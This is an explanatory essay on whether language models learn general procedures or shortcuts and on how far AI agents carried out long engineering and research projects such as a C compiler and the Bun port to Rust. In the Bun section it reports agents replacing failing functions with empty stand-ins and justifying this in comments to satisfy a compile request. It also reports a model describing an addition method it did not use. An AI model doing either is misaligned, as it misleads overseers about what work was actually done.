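These results may depend on how the models read numbers. The smaller Llama model reads any whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, the unit of text a language model reads and writes. The school method of addition needs separate digits, and Nikankin and colleagues accept that a model reading one digit at a time might work differently. They also sorted the neurons into categories that people recognise, which could hide a more orderly method, as happened with modular multiplication. Anyone proposing such a method would still have to explain why the model gets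 some sums wrong.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, works out a single sum. They built a more readable approximation of the model out of features, which are patterns of activity that often have a recognisable meaning. They traced how features influenced one another, then suppressed or replaced features in the original model to see whether its output changed as expected.

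The model adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One path estimates the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. Another path calculates the last digit exactly, from a memorised fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the answer.

In this simplified account, the estimate can be off by up to four without changing the answer, because the neighbouring candidates, 85 and 105, are each ten away from 95. An estimate of 89 would have led to 85. If the estimate is always within four of the true sum, the two paths together add every pair of two-digit numbers correctly. They then form a procedure for that class of problems, even though one path is only approximate.

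This method would not extend easily to longer numbers. To add two ten-digit numbers this way, the model would need to estimate a total in the billions to within four, or have an exact path that covered many more digits. Long addition avoids this problem because it deals with one column at a time.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it answered that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced this prompt too and found the same parallel paths. They think the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process. A model's description of a procedure is therefore weak evidence that it used that procedure.

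The feature for 6 + 9 was also active in texts with no written sum. In a table of astronomical measurements where earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, the model predicted that a period beginning at minute 6 would end at minute 45. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model predicted the year of publication, 1995, by in effect adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers swapped the 6 + 9 feature for one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

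The feature is a memorised fact, much like an entry in a multiplication table, but the model applies it wherever the text requires it. This is some evidence of generality, and it would be easy to miss in a study of written sums alone. The researchers say their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose successful cases to publish, so how often models reuse their parts in this way remains uncertain.

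### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts the movements of planets has also learned why they move as they do. They simulated 10 million solar systems, recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position. On solar systems outside its training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

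According to Newton's law of gravitation, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. A network that had learned the law should need little extra training to output the force. Vafa and colleagues trained their network on the correct forces at 1% of the points in our solar system, but it predicted the rest badly.

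They then trained it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and used a program to search for the formula that best fit its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of systems, and none was Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. When the researchers ran the same search on a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law every time.

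Networks trained on records of the board game Othello showed a similar gap. Their top choice of move was legal more than 99% of the time. But when researchers trained one of these networks further to reconstruct the board, its reconstructions often had wrong squares but the same legal moves as the real board. The network had retained enough information about the board to choose legal moves, as its original training required.

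Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure with orbits to how the data had been presented. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own symbol, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, and without an accurate representation of distance it could hardly learn a law that depends on distance.

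Liu and colleagues instead trained transformers on ordinary numerical coordinates, adding noise to the past positions so that the networks learned to cope with small errors. A network with access to the 100 most recent positions still represented the force only approximately, but it represented the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly. The astronomer Johannes Kepler had described orbits in much the same way before Newton explained them. A network restricted to the two most recent positions represented the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less well.

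This result weakens the conclusion that the first network had learned only unreliable rules of thumb, although Liu and colleagues used a simpler set-up and did not show that the original network had learned ellipses. The result also shows that a network can fail to learn Newton's law and still learn a sound method. A planet's orbit around a sun is an ellipse if nothing else disturbs it, and the networks with longer memories predicted distant positions more accurately. Training rewarded accurate predictions, and fitting an ellipse was the better way to make them.

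An ellipse is much less useful for problems outside that class, because it doesn't directly give the force and can't describe three bodies that pull strongly on one another. The researchers also obtained Newton's version by using their prior knowledge that two successive positions are enough to determine the next. Scientists studying unfamiliar phenomena may not know what restriction to impose.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on general-purpose models. They gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions at 450 moments, with the strength of the force at ten of them, and asked for the remaining values. Most of the results were poor. The test covered five solar systems, the researchers did not tell the models that the values were forces, and all three models are now more than a year old.

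### When problems get longer

A procedure should keep working as a problem grows, so researchers can also look for shortcuts by testing networks on larger problems. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) did this in *Faith and Fate* with tasks such as multiplying multi-digit numbers. They argued that language models solved multi-step problems largely by matching fragments of calculations from their training, and that accuracy fell rapidly as the number of steps increased.

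In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. The researchers used four puzzles that they could enlarge without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The other puzzles involved jumping checkers, stacking blocks, and ferrying pairs of people across a river. A simulator checked every move.

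Shojaee and colleagues compared versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without reasoning, allowing up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. On small puzzles, the ordinary versions did as well as the reasoning versions, or better. The reasoning versions did better on medium-sized puzzles, but the accuracy of both fell to zero on large ones. As puzzles approached that size, the reasoning versions wrote less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Even giving them an explicit algorithm did not help. The researchers concluded that the models had failed to develop a general ability to solve planning problems.

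Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the tests in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus. The objection to the river puzzles is plainly correct. The Apple researchers included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three people, which have no solution, and counted the models' answers as failures. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) confirms the mistake. The results for six or more pairs are worthless, but the other puzzles aren't affected.

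Lawsen also objected that the models ran out of tokens. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and Lawsen estimates that a model needs about ten tokens to write each move.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed to list them |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | about 1,300 |
| 9 | 511 | about 5,100 |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 41,000 |
| 13 | 8,191 | about 82,000 |
| 15 | 32,767 | about 328,000 |

A model cannot list the moves for 13 disks in 64,000 tokens, so its failure at 13 disks is not evidence about reasoning. But most of the models failed before they reached nine disks, as Lawsen acknowledged in a corrected version, and the moves for nine disks take less than a tenth of the limit. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) describes a similar test with a limit of 30,000 tokens. The models never reached that limit, so it was not the main cause of their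 failures.

In a revised explanation, Lawsen argued that models abandoned long lists even though they understood the pattern. One model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". This behavior probably accounts for some failures, but it fits less well with the Apple team's finding that, in failed attempts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often settled on a wrong answer early and used up the remaining tokens without correcting it.

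Lawsen then asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. The program is short because the solution is recursive. To move n disks, one moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to its destination, and then moves the n − 1 disks onto it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 nearly always wrote a correct program, in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran only a few trials.

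This is a good objection to the claim that the models lacked a general method for the puzzle. It isn't evidence that the models worked out the method themselves, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise. It also doesn't contradict the Apple team's observation that the models could not carry out the method reliably move by move. A small chance of error at each move would make long solutions fail, even for a model that knew the method perfectly.

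The collapse looks sudden partly because of how we measure size. Going from seven disks to nine quadruples the number of moves. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) lists the growth in solution length as one of three properties that limit what such models can learn, along with the number of possible moves and how locally each move acts. The solution length grows in proportion to the number of blocks, roughly with the square of the number of checkers, and exponentially with the number of disks.

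The length of a solution is also different from its difficulty. Lawsen points out that each move in the Tower of Hanoi is easy to work out. Finding the shortest way to rearrange a set of blocks, however, can require a difficult search. The Apple puzzles tested, in different proportions, whether a model can follow a method through many steps without a slip and whether it can find a solution that takes a hard search.

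### Do shortcuts inside a network limit what it can solve?

A network that uses partial rules may still be able to solve problems in general. People also know 6 + 9 by heart and estimate the size of a sum before they calculate it. They can add ten-digit numbers because they write down one column at a time, which splits a long problem into short ones they can solve from memory. A language model that writes out intermediate steps can do the same. Nikankin et al. and Lindsey et al. studied sums that the models answered immediately, so their findings don't set a limit on what a model can do with many written steps.

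The written method works only if the model gets each step right and keeps track of its place. The Apple results suggest that reasoning models of early 2025 could not do this reliably over hundreds of moves. A model can avoid this problem by writing a program and running it, because the computer carries out the steps exactly, regardless of how the network itself does arithmetic. If the program is correct, the model has used a procedure, just as an engineer would by writing a program instead of listing 32,767 moves by hand.

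Finding the right procedure for an unfamiliar problem is a harder requirement. The Tower of Hanoi is a poor test of this because its solution is widely known. The ARC-AGI-3 games are a better test. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at them using its own symbolic rules and programs, which is stronger evidence of generality than any number of correct Hanoi programs.

Shortcuts can still cause errors at this stage, because the network has to interpret the problem before it can write the program. If it mistakes an unusual problem for a familiar one, the computer will run a program that solves the wrong problem. Shortcuts matter even more when the network's output is the final result, as when a network steers a car, because no separate program does the exact work.

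## Can AI systems carry out engineering work from start to finish?

An engineer in charge of a project decides what the result must do, divides the work into parts, tests those parts and traces failures to their causes. Writing a correct program for the Tower of Hanoi requires hardly any of this. But in 2026, several people gave AI agents projects that would take human specialists months, and recorded how much help the agents needed.

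### A C compiler written by 16 agents

A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions for a processor. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one for the C language in early 2026. He asked them to write it from scratch in another language, Rust, with no outside libraries. It had to be compatible with GCC, a long-established free compiler, and able to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. He specified a few features of the design but left the agents to work out how to build them.

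The harness started a new session whenever an agent finished a task, so the work continued without a person at the computer. Each agent had its own copy of the code. It claimed a task, such as handling "if" statements, by creating a small text file, and the other agents had to choose something else. When it finished, it merged its changes into a shared copy. The agents had no overall plan and mostly took on whatever problem seemed most obvious next.

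Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and feedback the agents received. He found good test suites for compilers, wrote scripts to build well-known open-source programs, watched for the agents' mistakes and designed new tests to catch them. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so he added automatic checks to prevent this. He also had to shorten the test output, because pages of it crowded out information the agents needed. Since agents would run tests for hours without making progress, he gave them an option to run only 1% or 10% of the tests.

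The agents got stuck on the Linux kernel because it is a single large program, so they couldn't divide the work as they could with the hundreds of separate failures in a test suite. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's fixes.

Carlini solved this with a new test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the selected files were fine. If it failed, an agent could recompile some of those files with GCC and try again. Engineers similarly narrow down a fault by swapping suspect parts for good ones. If one file in 1,024 is faulty, halving the suspects each time isolates it in ten builds. Each agent could now work on different files. However, some faults appeared only when two particular files were compiled together, and finding those took another technique.

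The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. It produced a compiler of about 100,000 lines of code. The compiler can compile Linux for three processor families and large programs such as the PostgreSQL database, and it passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. Opus 4.5, the previous model, had produced a working compiler that could not compile any large real project.

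The compiler isn't a full replacement for GCC. Its own assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program, still had faults, so Carlini used GCC's for his demonstration. Even with all its optimisations on, the compiler produces less efficient programs than GCC does with optimisation off. On x86 processors, used in most PCs, Linux also needs a small piece of 16-bit code to start up. The agents' compiler could produce correct code for this, but it took up more than 60 kilobytes and Linux allows only 32, so the compiler calls GCC for this step. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these limitations, without full success, and new features and repairs kept breaking existing features.

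### Moving Bun to another language

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote the first version in Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory themselves. Mistakes in doing this caused many of Bun's crashes and memory leaks. Another language, Rust, releases memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many of the errors that Sumner's team kept having to fix.

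*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days in May. Sumner works at Anthropic, which had bought Bun the previous December, and he used an unreleased version of the company's Claude Fable 5. He describes in detail what went wrong, but Anthropic both sells the model and owns the project.

Sumner made the main decisions before the agents wrote any code. He chose Rust, chose to convert everything at once, and asked for a close translation that his team would still recognise. He then spent about three hours with Claude working out how to translate Zig patterns into Rust. Agents turned this discussion into a guide and compiled a table of how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. Sumner read both, then tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

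For each file, one agent wrote the translation and two others reviewed it for faults. The reviewers saw the changes but not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Another agent then applied the corrections. At the peak, about 64 agents worked at once.

The first full run went wrong within two minutes because agents sharing a folder used commands that hid or erased one another's work. Sumner had the process changed to forbid those commands. Later, when he asked for every part of the program to compile, some agents replaced faulty functions with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify it. This met the literal request but left the program without those functions. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours. For most of the 11 days, he read the agents' output and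 corrected the process instead of fixing the code by hand.

Bun already had a large test suite, written in a language that did not depend on Zig. On one version of Linux, the suite contains 60,624 tests, which make nearly 1.4 million checks. The agents first fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and then worked through the failing tests. Sumner merged the new version once every test passed on six platforms and he had confirmed that the tests were really running.

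The work before the merge cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that it would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year. If he is right, that is about $55,000 for each year of an engineer's work, not counting his own time.

The new version had 19 known regressions, which are faults in things that used to work, and the team has since fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. Translating a line into its closest lookalike usually works, but it failed for a line that added a file to a list while checking a condition. The Zig line ran in every version of the program, but the Rust equivalent is left out of the version that users receive, so the file never reached the list. In another case, an agent left a temporary value in the code for a later stage to replace, and no later stage did. This cut the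 number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

By July, Sumner's team had counted 128 bugs that were present in the last Zig version and fixed in the new one. In a test that built the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 to 609 megabytes. Anthropic had also started shipping the new version inside its coding assistant, Claude Code. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found evidence for this in his own copy, which contained a Bun version number newer than any official release.

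### Did the agents only copy what already existed?

Both projects had a working program to imitate. GCC already compiled Linux, and every Zig file showed what its Rust counterpart had to do. One could therefore argue that the agents reused familiar patterns on a larger scale, and that neither project gives much evidence of how well they handle unfamiliar problems.

For Bun, this is largely correct. Sumner wanted a mechanical translation because it was the least risky option, so the agents did not have to invent a design. The compiler is less clear. Carlini calls it a "clean-room" implementation because the agents had no internet access. But the training text of a model like Opus 4.6 almost certainly includes compiler textbooks and the source code of real compilers, so the agents could still have recalled existing designs.

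However, the objection doesn't account for the debugging. When a kernel crashed because the new compiler had mistranslated one file, the bug was in code that hadn't existed a week earlier, so the agents could not have memorised the repair. GCC helped them find the file, but they still had to work out what the compiler had got wrong. The same is true of most of Bun's 16,000 compiler errors. Each problem was probably of a familiar kind, but human engineers also spend much of their time on new instances of familiar problems.

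The agents also failed at some tasks despite having a reference. They could not produce start-up code that fits within Linux's limit, even though GCC can and the target was clear. Tests could not show them how to organise a growing program so that repairs stopped breaking other parts of it. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the agents' code and was generally impressed. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) summarises his view that AI has automated implementation, which makes design and long-term maintenance more important.

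### Problems with no known answer

Open problems in mathematics have no reference solution, but any proposed solution still faces a very strict test. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, maintains a list of more than 1,200 problems posed by Paul Erdős. For a benchmark by the research organisation Epoch AI, he chose 68 conjectures that he considered important and difficult, all unsolved as of August 2026. One group concerns the smallest number of colours needed to colour every point of a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians have narrowed the answer to 5, 6 or 7, and the benchmark includes a separate conjecture for each.

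*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports how five models did on 68 conjectures, which they had to prove or disprove in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Each model had one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, proving one and disproving the other with a counterexample, in about 15 hours each. The other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

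Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and different settings, and Astra solved three more.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Anyone paying for such work has to pay for the failed attempts as well as the successful ones. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. That is much more than the successful attempts cost on their own, though it may still be a good price for a result that would interest specialists.

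A score of 3% is low, but it is hard to compare with the success of the compiler, because mathematicians had tried and failed to solve these problems, whereas many engineers could write a C compiler. The score may also understate Astra's mathematics, because writing a proof in Lean can be a large project. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, its proof was 18 pages long, but the later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result that the paper could cite.

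The count had risen to 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of these solutions came from a release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI that month. The list includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, and leaves out failed attempts, so 17 out of 68 is not a success rate. It does show that the September score was not an upper limit.

Nobody knew the answers, so no model could have memorised them. Agents can therefore solve problems without a finished solution to imitate, at least in mathematics. But Astra had plenty of support, including mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers. People had also turned each question into an exact statement beforehand, or reviewed an AI system's attempt to do so.

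The formal statement needs careful checking, because a correct proof of the wrong statement is useless. In August, OpenAI announced that Astra had solved ten other open problems with Lean proofs. SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out that mathematicians still had to confirm that each formal statement matched the original question and judge whether the result mattered.

Outside mathematics and software, a test may require a laboratory. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that Claude matched or outperformed leading human experts at designing proteins that bind to a variety of chosen targets. This is the company's account of its own model, but a laboratory can measure whether a protein binds, so the task has a clear test, though a slower and more expensive one than in mathematics or software.

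### Research with no fixed test

Much engineering begins with a vague request, and part of the job is deciding what counts as success. AI research is an extreme case. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a certain type of model no longer resembles its training data.

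Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 for each question, plus full internet access and computing power for experiments. It had to write a paper good enough for the conference. The original authors then graded its papers as they would any submission.

The AI agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented computers that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. In one run, a repeat of an experiment seemed to reverse the main finding, but the agent rechecked the statistics and found an error. Before the study, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix, but this did not happen. The researchers did repair a fault in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for more readable drafts.

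The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents had begun with reasonable ideas, similar to their own early ones. But the agents tested these ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and gave them up too soon. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other ruled out six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and wrote a paper arguing that the model's internal workings contained no useful signal. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

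The agents fell short despite getting feedback. A separate AI reviewer read their drafts, never recommended acceptance, and raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents responded by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims. Neither started again with a different approach, although both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written the submissions. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The agents had to submit a paper regardless of what they found, which may have pushed them towards negative results. The collaborators disagree about whether the main problem was creativity, judgement or fixation on an early idea.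 A second test on one question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's harness, produced most of the same failures, so the model and harness probably do not explain them. The study did not test GPT-6 Astra or anything newer.

The same group had earlier found that a similar set-up with an older model could build and release an iPhone app by itself. Unlike a research paper, which has to contribute something new, an app can succeed by doing something ordinary competently. The rejected papers are therefore evidence about open-ended research, but weak evidence about loosely specified work in general.

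### How much help do the laboratories' own researchers give?

The companies that build these models also use them for daily work, on a far larger scale than any experiment. Their figures on this use are self-reported. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

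Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI presents this as evidence that agents still need significant human steering, although this figure doesn't measure how much work the interventions involved. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out uncertain cases. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, and people still chose the research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

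Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic said that Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area it measured. Full autonomy would include identifying the problem and deciding what to do about it.

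There is reason to be careful with these figures because Anthropic is assessing itself. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the automation of its research and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. Its criticisms included the small sample and the wording of a staff survey. They don't directly apply to the new index, which draws on internal work records. The company's admissions of human help are easier to believe than its claims of progress, since it has little reason to exaggerate how much help its product needs.

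### Which steps still came from people?

The projects differ in how much of an engineer's work people did in advance.

| Project | Requirements | Dividing the work | Tests | Finding faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | Supervising researcher | Agents, until the kernel | Existing suites, GCC and the researcher's scripts | Agents, using the researcher's comparison with GCC |
| Bun port | Supervising engineer and the old program | Engineer and agents | Bun's existing suite | Agents, while the engineer corrected their process |
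| Erdős problems | Mathematicians, with AI help on some formal statements | Agent | Lean's proof checker | Agent |
| Research papers | Authors set the question, agents decided what would answer it | Agents | Agents' own experiments and AI reviews | Agents fixed the software but not the research design |

Agents can write large amounts of code and find faults in it over days or weeks, including faults that nobody has seen before. This takes more than reusing stored answers, and it makes up much of an engineer's daily work. The evidence is strongest where people or earlier software had already defined the correct result. But it comes from a handful of projects, and people are more likely to write about those that worked. These accounts do not show how often such projects succeed or how many hidden errors remain in the finished code.

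People contributed most when the agents needed to change how they were working. The 16 agents on the compiler kept overwriting one another until Carlini reorganised the work, and Sumner had to stop the agents on Bun from replacing difficult functions with empty ones. Nobody redirected the agents writing research papers, which kept revising the same drafts although they had the money, time and critical reviews they needed to start again.

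## Why can a picture bear errors that a program cannot?

One wrong value in a photograph changes the colour of a single pixel, but one wrong value in a program can affect much more. When agents moved Bun to Rust, they left one temporary value in the code that lowered the maximum filename length, and some real projects later ran into that limit.

Suppose a system gets 99.9% of the elements of its output right. An image of a million pixels will then contain about 1,000 wrong ones. If they are scattered, the image looks slightly dusty but is still easy to recognise. A program of 1,000 lines will contain one wrong line on average. That line may only misspell a message, but if it is the one that checks whether an account holds enough money before a payment goes out, the program is dangerous to use.

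The wrong pixels are harmless only while they are scattered. A thousand of them clustered together would fill a square about 32 pixels wide, enough to hide a distant face or a number plate. A neural network that has learned a shortcut can make mistakes that cluster in the same way.

### What makes an output tolerant of errors?

Error tolerance is how many errors, and of what kind, an output can contain and still serve its purpose. It depends on both the output and its use, so fields such as image recognition or programming don't have a fixed tolerance. A radiologist looking for a tumour a few pixels wide cannot accept noise that nobody would notice in a holiday snapshot. A programmer who sketches a script to explain an idea to a colleague can accept a line that doesn't run.

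Errors do little harm when they average out. If one black pixel in a million turns white, the average brightness of the image changes by a millionth of the full range. If n measurements have independent errors of typical size s, their average has an error of about s/√n, so ten thousand measurements each off by about 10% give an average off by about 0.1%. This works only if the errors fall in both directions, since measurements that are all 10% too high give an average that is 10% too high. Other outputs need every part to be right. A proof with one false step does not establish its conclusion, and an account number with one wrong digit does not identify the intended account.

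Redundancy also helps a picture bear errors. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so software can replace a stray dot with the median of the pixels around it. Readers can likewise restore a missing letter from the rest of the word. The digits of an account number give no such clues about one another, so payment card issuers add a digit calculated from the others. If someone mistypes any one digit, the check fails, which shows that the number is wrong but not which digit to change. Most lines of a program also contain information found nowhere else in it. Programmers add redundancy by declaring what type of data each variable holds and by writing tests, which express part of the requirement a second time.

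The harm an error does also depends on whether anyone notices it. *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on the safety of aircraft systems, defines a latent failure as one that nothing detects or announces when it occurs. Such a failure may do no harm by itself, but it can remove a backup that the crew think they still have. Manufacturers therefore have to deal with latent failures that could combine with another fault to cause a disaster, and some aircraft need scheduled maintenance checks to look for them. Similarly, a program that stops with an error message usually does less harm than one that keeps running and pays people the wrong amounts for six months.

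Finally, some errors are easy to undo. A deleted file can be restored in a few minutes if there is a backup, but is otherwise lost. Engineers can therefore raise error tolerance without lowering the error rate by keeping backups, holding payments for a day before sending them, or having a person confirm any permanent action.

### What does an error cost?

A simple formula combines most of these considerations:

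expected loss = error rate × chance of going unnoticed × cost

Damage here means the harm done by one unnoticed error. Redundancy makes errors easier to notice, and backups reduce the damage. Damage is also low when errors average out, but high when one error ruins the whole output. The invented figures below show how the formula works for three outputs with 1,000 elements each.

| Output | Error rate | Chance of going unnoticed | Cost of one unnoticed error | Expected loss per 1,000 elements |
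|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo tags | 5% of tags | 90% | $0.01 | $0.45 |
| Speech transcript | 5% of words | 20% | $0.10 | $1 |
| Payment routine | 0.1% of lines | 10% | $10,000 | $1,000 |

Hardly anyone checks photo tags, but a wrong one only makes a picture harder to find. Readers of a transcript notice most wrong words because the sentence stops making sense. The payment routine's error rate is one-fiftieth of the photo tagger's, and its errors are much more likely to be caught, but its expected loss is over 2,000 times as large. To reduce that loss to 45 cents only by writing better code, the programmer could make at most one mistake in about 2.2 million lines.

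How an output is used can change the expected loss as much as the output itself does. If a hospital used the same transcription software for drug doses, and an unnoticed error cost $10,000 on average, the expected loss per 1,000 words would rise from $1 to $100,000 with no change in the software.

Rabanser and colleagues similarly multiply the chance that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of the violations, following a classical definition of risk. They leave this safety score out of their overall reliability score. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still look good on average. On their severity scale, a high-severity violation counts only four times as much as a low-severity one. That may be adequate for comparing agents, but actual losses can differ by far more. In the invented example, an unnoticed error in the payment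 routine causes a million times the loss of a wrong photo tag.

Expected loss has a similar weakness. It is the same for a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 billion as for a certain loss of $1,000, but a company that could not survive losing $1 billion has good reason to treat them differently. The formula also leaves out the cost of errors that someone notices, which can be large if people have to check many outputs.

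### Can software tolerate errors?

Some software can bear errors, and engineers have tried to use this to save energy, an approach called approximate computing. A computer uses a good deal of power to make sure that every bit is right. Lowering a circuit's voltage or refreshing memory less often saves power but occasionally produces a wrong value.

The difficulty is keeping wrong values out of the parts of a program that need exact ones. *EnerJ* (Sampson, Dietl and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of software that draws images. A few wrong pixels may be acceptable or even invisible. But an error in a jump table, which determines which part of the program runs next, could cause a crash, and even a small error in the file format could make the image unreadable.

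EnerJ, an extension of the programming language Java, separates the two kinds of data. Programmers label some data as approximate, and everything else remains exact. Unless the programmer explicitly allows it at that point, the compiler rejects a program that copies an approximate value into an exact variable or uses one in a condition that controls what the program does next. Approximate values also cannot be used as positions in a list, because a wrong position could make the program read or overwrite the wrong memory.

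Sampson and colleagues labelled nine existing programs and simulated them on hypothetical hardware that made occasional errors. They estimated that the processor and memory would use 9% to 48% less energy, depending on the program and on how many errors the hardware was allowed to make. At the mildest setting, most programs produced nearly the same output as before, and the approximate version of a 3D image was hard to tell from the exact one. At higher settings the image became noisier but stayed recognisable. Two programs for scientific calculation lost considerable accuracy even at the medium setting. The researchers regard their energy estimates as optimistic because the estimates leave out the overhead of switching between exact and approximate operation.

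One of the nine programs reads barcodes from photographs. Its input is a picture, but its output is text that is either right or wrong, and the researchers graded it that way. They had to let approximate values affect exact ones more often in this program than in any of the others, because its next step often depends on whether a particular pixel is black. They labelled only 4% of its declarations, the places where a program introduces a piece of data.

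A year later, a related group replaced parts of ordinary programs with neural networks (Esmaeilzadeh, Sampson and colleagues, 2012, *Neural Acceleration for General-Purpose Approximate Programs*). In their method, a programmer marks a function whose results can be imprecise. The compiler records the function's inputs and outputs while the program runs, trains a small network to imitate the function, and replaces the function with the network. A special circuit then runs the network.

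A program that finds edges in images illustrates this. For each pixel, a function takes the brightness of a three-by-three block and estimates how sharply the brightness changes there. Researchers trained a network with just eight hidden units on 262,144 examples from a single image, and it replaced the function well enough for new images. But the code that works out which nine pixels to read had to remain exact, because a wrong address could make the program access memory it should not.

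In simulations of six programs, the method made them 2.3 times as fast on average and cut energy use to about a third. One program ran 11 times as fast, but another became 24% slower. The average error in the output was between 3% and 10%. In each program's output, at least 80% of the elements had an error below 10%, so up to 20% had an error of 10% or more.

Jacob Cannell compares machine learning with computer graphics, where he says everything is an approximation. His claim therefore holds for the colours in a graphics program but not for its memory addresses. Someone also has to decide which parts can be approximate. In both projects this was left to programmers, because it depends on what the program is for.

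### What happens when random changes hit a program?

The programmers in those projects chose code that could tolerate errors. Schulte, Fry and colleagues tested code that had not been chosen this way (*Software Mutational Robustness*, 2012). They took 22 programs and made one random change at a time, by deleting a piece of code, copying it to another place, or swapping two pieces. They changed only code that the programs' tests ran, since tests cannot catch a change in code they never reach. On average, 36.8% of the changed programs still passed every test.

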